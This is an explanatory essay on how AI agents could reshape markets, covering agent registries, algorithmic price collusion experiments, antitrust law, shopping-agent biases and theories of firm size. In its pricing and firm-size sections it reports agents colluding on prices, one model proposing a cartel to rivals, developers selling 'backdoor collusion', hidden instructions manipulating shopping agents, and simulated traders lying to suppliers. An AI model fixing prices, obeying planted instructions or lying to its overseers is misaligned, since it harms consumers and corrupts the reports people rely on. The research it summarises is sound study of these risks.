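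The sandbox's more basic weakness is that separation costs money. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value comes from what it does for people. But every useful connection also lets problems spread outside the sandbox. And if most of the delivery company's work passed through the sandbox, freezing the market to contain a crash would stop the company's deliveries. They recommend starting with small pilots, such as a university's energy grid or a city's fleet of driverless delivery vehicles. These would test the technology, but not under competition, because a pilot on one campus has no rival campus undercutting it by leaving out the safeguards.

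### If one country opts out

A government that adopts these designs has to worry about countries that don't. Tomašev and colleagues write that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is, because that depends on everyone's combined choices.

Registration could work even if some countries don't require it. Suppose it adds 3% to an agent's costs, and the countries that require it make up 80% of the market. If buyers there refuse to deal with unregistered agents, an agent that opts out saves 3% but loses four-fifths of its customers. If those countries make up only 10% of the market, many agents will give up the customers there instead of registering. A large bloc can therefore impose its rules on foreign agents, as Australia hopes to do to foreign AI companies, while a small country acting alone may lose the service.

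The calculation assumes that buyers can tell who did the work. But a route plan arrives as a file and, unlike a shipment of brake pads, doesn't have to pass through customs. A registered agent in one country could buy plans from an unregistered agent in another and resell them under its own name. Regulators could make the reseller liable for everything it resells, which would give it a reason to check its suppliers. But regulators would again have to look for evidence in foreign records that they have no power to inspect.

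A separate agent currency is much more fragile than a registry, which weakens in proportion to how much of the market stays outside it. If even one country lets an exchange swap credits for dollars without limits, an agent anywhere can send its credits there, and the $10,000 cap no longer protects anyone. Other countries could refuse to recognise credits that had passed through that exchange, but only as long as they could trace them.

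Which country opts out also matters a great deal. If a small tax haven refuses to register agents, the United States can threaten its banks. If the United States or China refuses, most other countries depend too heavily on its models and chips to threaten its banks. The United States and China are therefore best able to make a common system work, but could also most easily wreck it.

### Agents working for regulators and citizens

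Agents could also work for regulators. A labour inspectorate with ten inspectors can visit few depots, but its agents could read every delivery company's shift records each night and flag illegal shifts. Other agents could pose as customers to test for fraud, or search government websites for weaknesses. In October, several Australian government sites went offline for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants the government to use such tools to find weaknesses before others do, according to Information Age.

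Citizens might gain even more, because many of their rights take too much effort to use. A courier who is underpaid by $40 a month won't hire a lawyer. An agent could spot the shortfall, draft the complaint and find thirty colleagues with the same problem for perhaps a few dollars. Agents could also help residents understand a planning application or respond to a government consultation. Companies now respond to consultations far more often than residents do because they can pay people to do it.

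The company would have agents too, and probably better ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They fear that the wealthy will buy better agents and use them to become wealthier still, partly by finding loopholes faster than anyone can close them. If both sides get agents that are twice as good, the courier may be no better off against the company than before. The gain is largest where one side previously had no help, as with the $40 complaint.

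One proposed remedy draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a fair society beginning with an auction in which everyone had the same amount to spend. Each person's agent would get an equal budget of agent currency and bid for shared resources such as computing power or valuable data. The auction succeeds if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would stop rich users from using their wealth to outbid everyone else, but a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly. The auction also would not account for the wishes of people who had no agent or didn't want one. Finally, the companies that now own the computing power would have to hand it over to the auction, and equal budgets would not enable anyone to force them to do so.

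A regulator that rents its agents from the companies it regulates could also lose them in a dispute, or find them unusually poor at detecting their own developer's offences. It could instead run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, though the agents would be somewhat weaker. It would still need people who can judge the results. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people were in the government's plans.

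More complaints also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's warning about Medicare was accurate and came from the company responsible, yet it sat in an inbox for a day and a half. If agents made complaints almost effortless to file, that inbox might receive thousands a day, some of them false, like the tip Claude sent to Philadelphia. The agency would need its own agents to sort them, and a courier's genuine complaint would first have to get past a filter like the one that marked Claude's tip as spam.

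## Prices: whether competition and consumers still discipline sellers

A customer who is tired of late parcels can send the next parcel with a rival carrier, and if enough customers do that, the late carrier has to improve or close. This check works without complaints or inspectors, but it depends on rivals who want the business and customers who notice a better offer.

Suppose the delivery company carries 2,000 parcels a day at $10 each. Each parcel costs $8 to deliver, which leaves $4,000 a day for rent and profit. If the company raises its price to $11, it makes $3 a parcel, so it comes out ahead unless it loses more than a third of its parcels. If it loses only 200 parcels a day, it has $5,400 left. If it loses 1,800, it has $600, which won't cover a rent of $1,000 a day. The company will then go bankrupt unless it lowers the price or its owners cover the losses.

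### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Companies that agree to keep their prices high form a cartel, which competition law forbids. But pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

Suppose the delivery company has one rival, and each can charge $10 or $12. At $12, some people stop sending parcels. The table shows what each company has left per day after delivery costs.

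| | Rival charges $12 | Rival charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Company charges $12 | $6,000 each | Company $1,000, rival $7,000 |
| Company charges $10 | Company $7,000, rival $1,000 | $4,000 each |

On any single day, the company earns more by charging $10, whatever its rival charges. The same is true of the rival, so both would charge $10 if they competed for only one day. But they compete every day. If the company undercuts its rival once, it gains $1,000, but if both then charge $10 for three days before prices recover, it loses $2,000 on each of those days.

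Two programs can discover this by trial and error:

1. One program tries $10 and earns $7,000.
2. The other has lost most of its customers, so it tries $10 too, and both earn $4,000.
3. After many such episodes, the first program's records link a price cut with several poor days.
4. It goes back to $12, and the other program, which has recorded the same pattern, follows.
5. Both now stay at $12, because any cut brings a punishing cut in return.

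Customers then pay $2 extra on each of 3,000 parcels a day, and another 1,000 parcels go unsent, although nobody at either company has spoken to anyone at the other.

Software also lets rivals punish a price cut faster. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that a firm that undercuts its rivals profits only until they respond. If the rivals' managers review prices once a month, the firm can gain a month of extra sales, but it gains almost nothing if their software checks every minute.

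### From simulated sellers to German petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show clearly that programs can learn this strategy. Its programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updates the matching entry each time it tries a price. Two such programs competed in 1,000 simulated markets. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round.

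Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned an average of 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competing firms. To check that this was collusion and not poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, by about 13% in a typical case, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. In the main setting, the extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly gain with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

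In one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. A firm that changed its price every minute would need more than a year and a half to complete that many rounds, and many of its prices in the meantime would be close to random. Critics therefore doubted that real companies would use such software.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provided evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. About a fifth of stations did this. Because stations that adopt software might differ from others in other ways, the researchers predicted each station's adoption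 from how many other stations of its brand had adopted.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised profit margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its increases. Collusion would produce this pattern, and better forecasting doesn't easily explain it, because forecasting should have helped isolated stations too. The main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. They also note that they have no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company.

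Language models removed the problem of slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer. Each agent saw its own sales and both sellers' prices, and wrote notes for its next round. With costs of 1.00, the competitive price in this market was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

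The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. One version reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and their prices averaged 1.69. The other repeated that profit came first, and prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly level. To find out why, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A manager could easily write either version without realising that the choice would cost customers money.

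### Newer models, and what breaks their collusion

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions that had led to the higher prices. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-4's profits had come close to the monopoly level with the same instructions, so the newer agents competed somewhat harder but still charged well above the competitive price. Better reasoning may never remove the problem entirely, because a good strategist in a market with two sellers can work out that a price war would reduce its profits.

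But real competitors rarely use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period and short-sighted ones to consider only the near future.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
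| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Mixing model sizes barely helped customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The figure for three sellers is surprising, since more sellers should make collusion harder, but prices fell quickly once there were more than three.

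The two teams' results on patience don't fully agree. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit now was better than profit later, the average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. But that instruction was vague, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave their agents specific periods over which to maximise profit. A company that wanted its agent to compete would probably have to give equally specific instructions.

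In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) chose a market where collusion should be especially hard. Two sellers offer the same product, and the cheaper one gets every customer, so undercutting by a cent doubles a firm's sales. The researchers first paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination. After ten million rounds, prices had settled near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

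Language models that set prices for competing sellers can keep those prices high, depending on how the sellers use them. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round sustained high prices. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set new odds of charging each possible price. When two of these competed, prices fell towards cost. In some markets with one agent of each kind, one agent kept setting a high price and the other kept undercutting it slightly, but both charged well above cost. An inspector who read only the agents' instructions, or tested only the underlying model, could therefore miss the collusion.

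Agents that can message one another can also form explicit cartels. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a vending test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." A later model, Opus 5.5, refused to fix prices in a similar test. Training may well stop agents from proposing cartels, because messages that suggest a common price are easy to recognise. Silent collusion is harder to train away, because an agent that declines to start a price war may be making a legitimate business decision.

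All these experiments fix the number of sellers. In a real city, a company that charged $12 for a delivery costing $8 would attract new competitors, and agents make it cheaper to start a rival company. Collusion is more dangerous where it is hard for new sellers to enter, as for petrol stations in a small town. It could also get worse if competing sellers buy their agents from the same developer. Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI developer could sell "backdoor collusion", meaning agents that are valuable to each buyer partly because they keep prices high when rivals buy them too.

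This kind of collusion frees the companies' owners, not the agents, from the check of competition. The two companies receive the extra $2 a parcel, and their owners can switch the agents off.

### What the law says about pricing software

Competition law in the United States and Europe mainly forbids agreements between competitors, so merely charging the same high price as a rival is usually legal. Clark and Ershov note that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, even if the software learned to collude.

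American courts have been reluctant to infer an illegal agreement between competitors only because they use the same software. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a federal appeals court decided that competing Las Vegas hotels had not broken antitrust law by licensing the same pricing software, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. A California court also ruled for the software firm Yardi before trial, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States state antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025).

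Enforcers have had more success where software pools competitors' private information. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. The landlord Greystar agreed in a settlement to stop using tools that rely on competitors' non-public data, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic pricing first appellate decision settlement and new legislation part 2*. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that RealPage also settled with the department, which then proposed a final judgment for the court to approve. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed deal with another large landlord, and a federal court let a group of states pursue RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

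California and New York have gone further, becoming the first states to regulate pricing software itself, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). California's AB 325, signed on 6 October 2025, prohibits agreements to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm". The term covers any technology that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to influence a price, according to Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California*. The law also makes some claims easier to bring to court. New York's law bans algorithmic pricing in the rental market, and RealPage has challenged it. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic pricing bans go coast to coast* (2025) lists eight cities that restrict rent-setting algorithms, although Colorado's governor vetoed a similar state bill.

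Read literally, California's definition could include a general language model that two rival petrol stations both use, if each gives it the other's prices. But someone would still have to show that the stations had an agreement, and they may never have discussed one.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the main treaty forbids agreements and "concerted practices", meaning knowing cooperation that falls short of an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. A German reform of the same year may come closer to covering silent collusion, because the competition authority can now investigate an industry and order changes where competition has seriously and persistently failed, even if nobody has broken the law.

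Silent collusion between separate programs that see only public prices remains the hardest case. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But even a regulator who understood the model perfectly would have to decide which behaviour to ban. Colluding sellers punish a rival that cuts its price by cutting their own, but competing shops also respond to price cuts this way every day. Clark and Ershov mention testing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would have to copy the company's whole set-up, including how often the agent acts and what data it sees.

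### When agents do the shopping

Customers could have agents too, which might make raising prices much riskier. Few people compare delivery companies every morning, but an agent can do it for almost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and checking that the other side keeps its promises. In the example at the start of this section, a $1 increase made money when only 200 parcels a day went elsewhere. If customers had shopping agents, closer to 1,800 might go elsewhere.

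Sellers could respond by charging each customer a different price. Careful shoppers normally protect careless ones, because a shop with one price has to set it low enough to keep the customers who would otherwise leave. If the delivery company could identify the customers behind those 200 parcels, it would charge them $10 and everyone else $11, and would have $5,800 a day left instead of $5,400. Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded details from about nine companies on how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay.

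Shopping agents can also misunderstand what their users want, because a buyer may be unable to describe it fully or the agent may misinterpret a clear description. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about the school, commute, neighbours and kitchen, so a buyer's agent has many more ways to get it wrong.

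Hadfield and Koh separate two kinds of harm. The first falls on the individual buyer, who ends up with worse purchases at the same prices. The second affects everyone, because prices may stop reflecting what people want and so mislead sellers. This wider distortion disappears if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose that 10,000 households each want 10 bags of coffee a year, and each household's agent wrongly orders either 9 or 11, with equal chances. Total orders will usually be within about 200 bags of the correct 100,000, so the price barely moves, even though every household gets the wrong amount. If all the agents run on one model that always orders 11, sellers receive orders for 110,000 bags, so the price rises and farmers plant more coffee, although nobody wants the extra. If the shared model orders 9 in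 some years and 11 in others, its mistakes average out over time, but total orders swing between 90,000 and 110,000 bags because every agent makes the same mistake at once. If a single hospital chain buys half the coffee, an error by its agent can move the price even when all the other agents are right.

Of the two conditions, independence looks less likely to hold. Most agent products run on a few families of models, so millions of shoppers' agents could make the same mistakes. A third party who found a trick that worked on one model could use it against everyone whose agent runs on that model.

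Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which agents' imperfect choices push prices down, and consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

### Experiments on how agents choose among sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market to see how well shopping agents choose. Customers' agents looked for things such as a restaurant meal or a home repair, and businesses' agents replied with offers. The main experiments used 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. The researchers had written down what each customer wanted and would pay, so they could measure how good each purchase was.

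The best models of the time achieved nearly optimal results when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to find suitable businesses in a larger market. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Manipulation, such as invented credentials or instructions to the agent hidden in a business's messages, worked on some models, while others largely resisted it.

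A bias towards the first offer weakens prices as a check on sellers, even in a market with 300 of them. If the delivery company wins customers by replying a second sooner, it will spend money on faster replies before cheaper deliveries. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and a simple instruction to wait for several offers might remove much of the bias, though sellers would then look for another weakness to exploit.

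Another experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), put agents in a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The agents favoured cheaper and better-rated products, but their choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page, and different models preferred different positions. They tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to choose those the shop endorsed. A seller could win sales just by rewriting a product's description to suit the model.

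Human shoppers have similar weaknesses, which is why brands pay for shelves at eye level. But shoppers differ, and a shop can't rearrange its shelves for each of them. If one model shops for a third of the city, a seller only has to work out which products that model tends to choose, and the model's developer gains more power over sales than any single shopper has.

### Whose wants count

Even with fierce competition and perfect shopping agents, sellers respond to money rather than need. A household that spends $10,000 a month has ten times the influence on them of one that spends $1,000. If a rich household will pay more for a dog's birthday cake than a poor household can pay for bread, a baker will make the cake instead of the bread. This objection to markets is old, but wages have limited its force because most people earn enough for sellers to want their business.

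Suppose households' share of all spending falls from 70%, roughly the current American figure, to 30% as agents and machines take over work. The rest comes from governments and companies, including AI companies that buy chips, land and electricity.

| | Total spending | Household spending | Other spending | Sales lost if households spend a tenth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | $70 | $30 | 7% |
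| Household share falls to 30%, same total | $100 | $30 | $70 | 3% |
| Same share, total grows to $233 | $233 | $70 | $163 | 3% |
| Same share, total triples | $300 | $90 | $210 | 3% |

If total spending stays the same, household spending falls by more than half. If total spending triples, households can buy more than they do now, but a household boycott still does less than half as much damage to sellers as it would today. People could therefore become richer while losing influence over what the economy makes.

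Households' gains would also depend on what they wanted to buy. Factories can make more shoes when demand rises, but the supply of land near a city is fixed, and power stations take years to build. If households and companies each spent the same fraction of their money on a fixed supply of electricity, the households' share would fall from 70% to 30%. They would have less than half as much electricity as before, even though the economy had tripled in size.

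If the delivery company earned most of its income from carrying parts between data centres, it would schedule its vans around those deliveries, and residents would have to wait for their parcels. Its rivals would compete just as hard as before, but for the data centres' business.

### Whether an economy can run without mass demand

Javier Milei, Argentina's president, argued in his reply to Harari that dystopian predictions are self-defeating. An economy of "haves and have-nots" whose demand can't keep up with supply "will simply grind to a halt", he said, according to the text published by the Presidencia de la Nación. If he is right, the owners of capital will always need people with money to spend.

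His argument is good for a sudden change. Suppose household spending fell from $70 to $30 within a year and nothing replaced it. Total sales would fall from $100 to $60, and many companies would go bankrupt, including the ones whose machines had replaced the workers. Fear of that outcome could also stop companies from building the machines. Milei adds that capital takes time to build, which would give demand time to adjust, and that the Industrial Revolution unfolded over two centuries.

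Demand doesn't have to come from households. An AI company can buy chips from a manufacturer, which buys machine tools from a toolmaker, which rents agents from the AI company. Each company has paying customers, and none of them is a household. Korinek and Lockwood imagined an AI that owns all the capital and would work like this. In Edhan and Hellman's model, too, income from machines can eventually pay for more machines.

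One objection is that investment needs a purpose. Companies build chip factories because they expect someone to eventually buy something useful, and investors who expect no such buyer will stop investing. This argument applies to a boom built on mistaken hopes of selling to the public, but it works less well if a few owners have unlimited wants, such as private space programmes or larger AI models, because their spending can replace everyone else's. An agent instructed to grow a company might also keep reinvesting forever, even if the growth served no further purpose.

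A collapse in demand is therefore a real danger during a fast transition, but the need to avoid one doesn't guarantee that owners will keep sharing their income with the public. Investment, government spending or the owners' own consumption could sustain demand instead.

Even if Milei is right about the whole economy, no single company can act on it. When the delivery company replaces its forty couriers, it saves $8,000 a day in wages and loses only the few parcels they sent as customers.

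## Firm size: whether AI concentrates economic control

Customers can leave a carrier that delivers late only if another carrier exists. If one owner could run every van in the city more cheaply than rivals could run a few each, the rivals would have to close or sell. Companies have seldom grown that large, partly because no owner could know or manage enough to direct everything. AI agents could loosen both limits, but economists disagree about whether this would lead to a few giant firms or many small ones.

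### Scattered knowledge and the cost of managing

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner can run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among everyone in it. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and it is lost when officials compile statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. A courier at the delivery company knows that the lift in one tower block broke this morning, while managers at headquarters see only that deliveries there are slow. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

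That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices summarise it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, although few of them have heard about the closure. They would do the same if somebody found a valuable new use for tin, and they wouldn't need to know which had happened.

Eight years earlier, in *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) had asked why companies exist if prices coordinate people so well. Inside a company, a worker changes department because a manager says so, not because of a price. Coase answered that using a market costs money, since buyers have to discover prices and negotiate contracts. A company avoids some of those costs by doing the work itself. But as it grows, its managers find it harder to keep track of everything and more often put people and equipment in the wrong places. It stops growing when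 organising one more activity would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Suppose the delivery company would spend $700 a month finding garages, agreeing prices and checking their work, or $500 supervising its own mechanics. If the repairs cost the same either way, it will hire mechanics. It still won't make its own tyres, because nobody there knows how to run a tyre factory.

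### One headquarters and two depots

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to these limits if AI can collect local knowledge and process far more of it than any manager. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. At the delivery company, each manager would run a depot, and the question is who should own the depots and their vans.

Ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. No contract can make a manager get to know the local shopkeepers, for example. The parties make this kind of effort first and bargain over the proceeds later, and each party's share depends partly on what it could do without the others. A manager who owns the vans could carry on alone if the talks failed, so they can demand a larger share and have more reason to make the effort.

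The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers can't work together without headquarters. Let v be the value that an extra hour of a manager's effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and has only one depot to work with. Two more numbers describe the business:

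- λ (lambda), which is at least 1, is the gain from coordination. If headquarters directs both depots together, for instance by lending one depot's idle vans to the other, the hour adds λ × v.
- α (alpha), which is between 0 and 1, is local autonomy. If the manager works alone with one depot, the hour adds only α × v.

The manager's reward for the extra hour is then

headquarters owns both depots: T + λv/6

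each manager owns one depot: T + v/6 + αv/2

where T is a third of what the hour adds when all three work together, which is the same in both cases. The fractions are probabilities. In a random order of joining, the manager comes before headquarters half the time, and comes second, straight after headquarters, one time in six.

Managers therefore try harder under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

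λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also tries harder when it owns the depots. So whenever this condition holds, central ownership produces a larger surplus (the value of the output minus the cost of everyone's effort).

The next table gives the manager's reward, leaving out T, when v is $6 and λ is 2. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Headquarters owns the depots | Managers own the depots |
|---|---|---|
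| Managers could do little alone (α = 0.2) | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Managers could do half as well alone (α = 0.5) | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Managers could do little alone, and can't hand over what they know | $1.00 | $1.60 |

In the top row, λ exceeds the threshold of 1 + 3α, which is 1.6, so central ownership is better. With α at 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.5, and the managers would work harder if they owned the vans. Central ownership could still be better in that case, because headquarters' extra effort might outweigh the managers' lost effort. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary.

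### Knowledge that managers can't hand over

The top two rows assume that headquarters can use a depot as well as its manager can. Hayek's objection is that it can't, because much of the manager's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't easily write it down or hand it over. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this to the model by making a depot worthless to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge.

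Headquarters can still own both depots, but when it works with only one manager, the two of them have no use for the other depot, so there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward under central ownership falls from λv/6 to v/6, the $1.00 in the table's last row. Headquarters' reward is now the same whoever owns the vans. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is. This result states Hayek's conclusion as a theorem.

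AI could undo this result by recording what the managers know. Software can already learn from scanned documents, recorded calls and sensor data, and it can find patterns that no manager had noticed. If headquarters can use data from the couriers' phones and the vans' sensors to learn about every broken lift and every shop that closes early, it can take over the managers' knowledge along with the vans. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again, and the rewards return to those in the top row.

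Some companies began doing this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said managers were there to carry out the plan, not make it. From 1987, Walmart used a private satellite network to see each shop's sales as they happened, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock.

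In the model, everyone agrees on who will own what before the work begins, so managers could ask for compensation. But a company that records its managers' calls may never offer them any. Managers who expect this have a reason to keep what they know to themselves, and the model leaves out that kind of resistance.

### More depots than headquarters can follow

Even if every manager's knowledge were on file, somebody would have to read it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N similar depots, of which headquarters can keep track of only K. Central ownership is then better if

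λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 depots, with λ still at 2 and α at 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 50 of them, the condition fails, because λ would have to exceed about 2.4. It holds once headquarters can follow 61. AI raises K, because a model can process hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in much larger databases.

The formula multiplies the value of effort by the same λ whether headquarters coordinates two depots or a hundred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit this is a strong assumption. Two depots in the same city can lend each other vans, but two that are 300 miles apart gain much less from sharing a boss.

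### How a retailer can lose its whole share

Central control can make everyone's work more productive and still leave some people worse off. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) give the example of a wholesaler who improves the product and a retailer who understands the local customers. Revenue is the square root of the wholesaler's effort times the retailer's effort, and each bears a cost equal to half the square of their own effort.

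At first the wholesaler and the retailer each know something the other needs, so they split the revenue equally. Each gets only half of what extra effort brings in, so both put in less effort. Then digital technology gives the wholesaler the retailer's knowledge of local demand. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain, and pays the retailer just enough to make the work worthwhile. The table shows the results, multiplied by 32,000 to turn the fractions into dollars.

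| | Retailer's knowledge is essential | Wholesaler has the knowledge too |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Payment to the retailer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the retailer's effort | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Retailer's surplus | $3,000 | $0 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Total surplus | $6,000 | $8,000 |

The retailer receives the same payment for twice the effort, which costs four times as much because cost rises with the square of effort. Total surplus grows by a third, and the wholesaler gets all of the gain as well as the retailer's former share. These figures match the paper's table. The text beside the table mistakenly gives the original surplus as 1/8, or $4,000 on this scale, but the formulas give 3/16.

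The retailer still has the job but can no longer bargain over it, because it is now replaceable, like the couriers whose strike no longer costs the owners anything. It might try to charge for its data instead. Brynjolfsson and Benzell point out that this works poorly if other retailers' data would do almost as well, which is why they mention collective bargaining over data.

Their real-world case is the small town of Independence, Iowa, where Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year there. Total retail sales in the town rose by only $2.1 million, so Walmart probably took most of its sales from existing shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Walmart's success wasn't due only to its information systems, because it also had cheaper supplies and a large new store.

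### Companies without the old limits

Hadfield and Koh argue that the limits on firm size may come from traits peculiar to humans. People explain things slowly and leave much out, while agents can copy information to one another almost at once. Many people also dislike work and need supervision, but a developer can try to design an agent that never shirks. If management costs stay low as a company grows, it can become much larger before it reaches the point at which Coase said firms stop growing.

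Agents could also make growth self-reinforcing. An agent that dispatches vans can use the data it produces to learn to dispatch them better, and the company can give the improvement to every other agent it runs. A company with a hundred depots would learn faster than one with two, cut its costs further and win more customers. The same agents might transfer what they had learned to a different industry. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which firms can merge or split as the cost of organising them falls. In that model, the economy jumps from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries. Fewer and larger firms would probably also find it easier to keep prices high without agreeing to do so, and to influence the governments that regulate them.

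The weak point in this argument is supervision. Hadfield and Koh accept that advanced agents may be harder to control than employees. An agent could lie to headquarters about a late delivery, as some of Andon Labs' simulated traders lied to suppliers. Checking the reports of a thousand agents is a management cost in Coase's sense, and it may grow with the company.

Some knowledge may also stay local for a long time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machines trained on past data do worst in rare situations, and that people are still better at reading faces and handling awkward objects. Some decisions are too urgent to send to headquarters, such as when a driverless van has to brake. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot to be present. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but allow that local decisions may work better in times of upheaval.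 This fits Hayek's view that economic problems arise only when things change, since a headquarters with complete data on last year's customers may be badly wrong about this year's.

### How agents could make firms smaller

Coase pointed out that an invention can make firms larger or smaller. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant branch, but also to get quotes from outside suppliers. Whether firms grew or shrank depended on whether the cost of managing work internally fell more than the cost of buying it from outside. The same applies to AI agents, which could help a company manage its own mechanics but also arrange repairs with outside garages.

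| | Monthly cost of using garages | Monthly cost of supervising mechanics | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $700 | $500 | Own mechanics |
| Agents cut the first cost by 80% and the second by half | $140 | $250 | Garages |
| Agents cut the first cost by half and the second by 80% | $350 | $100 | Own mechanics |

Shahidi and colleagues give a good reason to take the middle row seriously. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and checking cheaper, and these are the main costs of using a market. They also expect large changes in what firms make and what they buy. Their argument doesn't establish whether firms will make more or buy more, because agents can monitor a firm's own departments as well as its suppliers.

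Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are wrong about who holds the hard-to-record knowledge. In a chain of franchised cafés, the local routines are already in a manual, and much of the tacit knowledge is held by people at headquarters who understand marketing and supply chains. If AI can record that knowledge, a café owner could use it without joining the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals working with AI matched teams working without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can decentralize control in this way, but expect control to be centralized where the gains from coordination are large. Both views could be right about different industries, since a café needs little coordination with other cafés and a delivery network needs a great deal.

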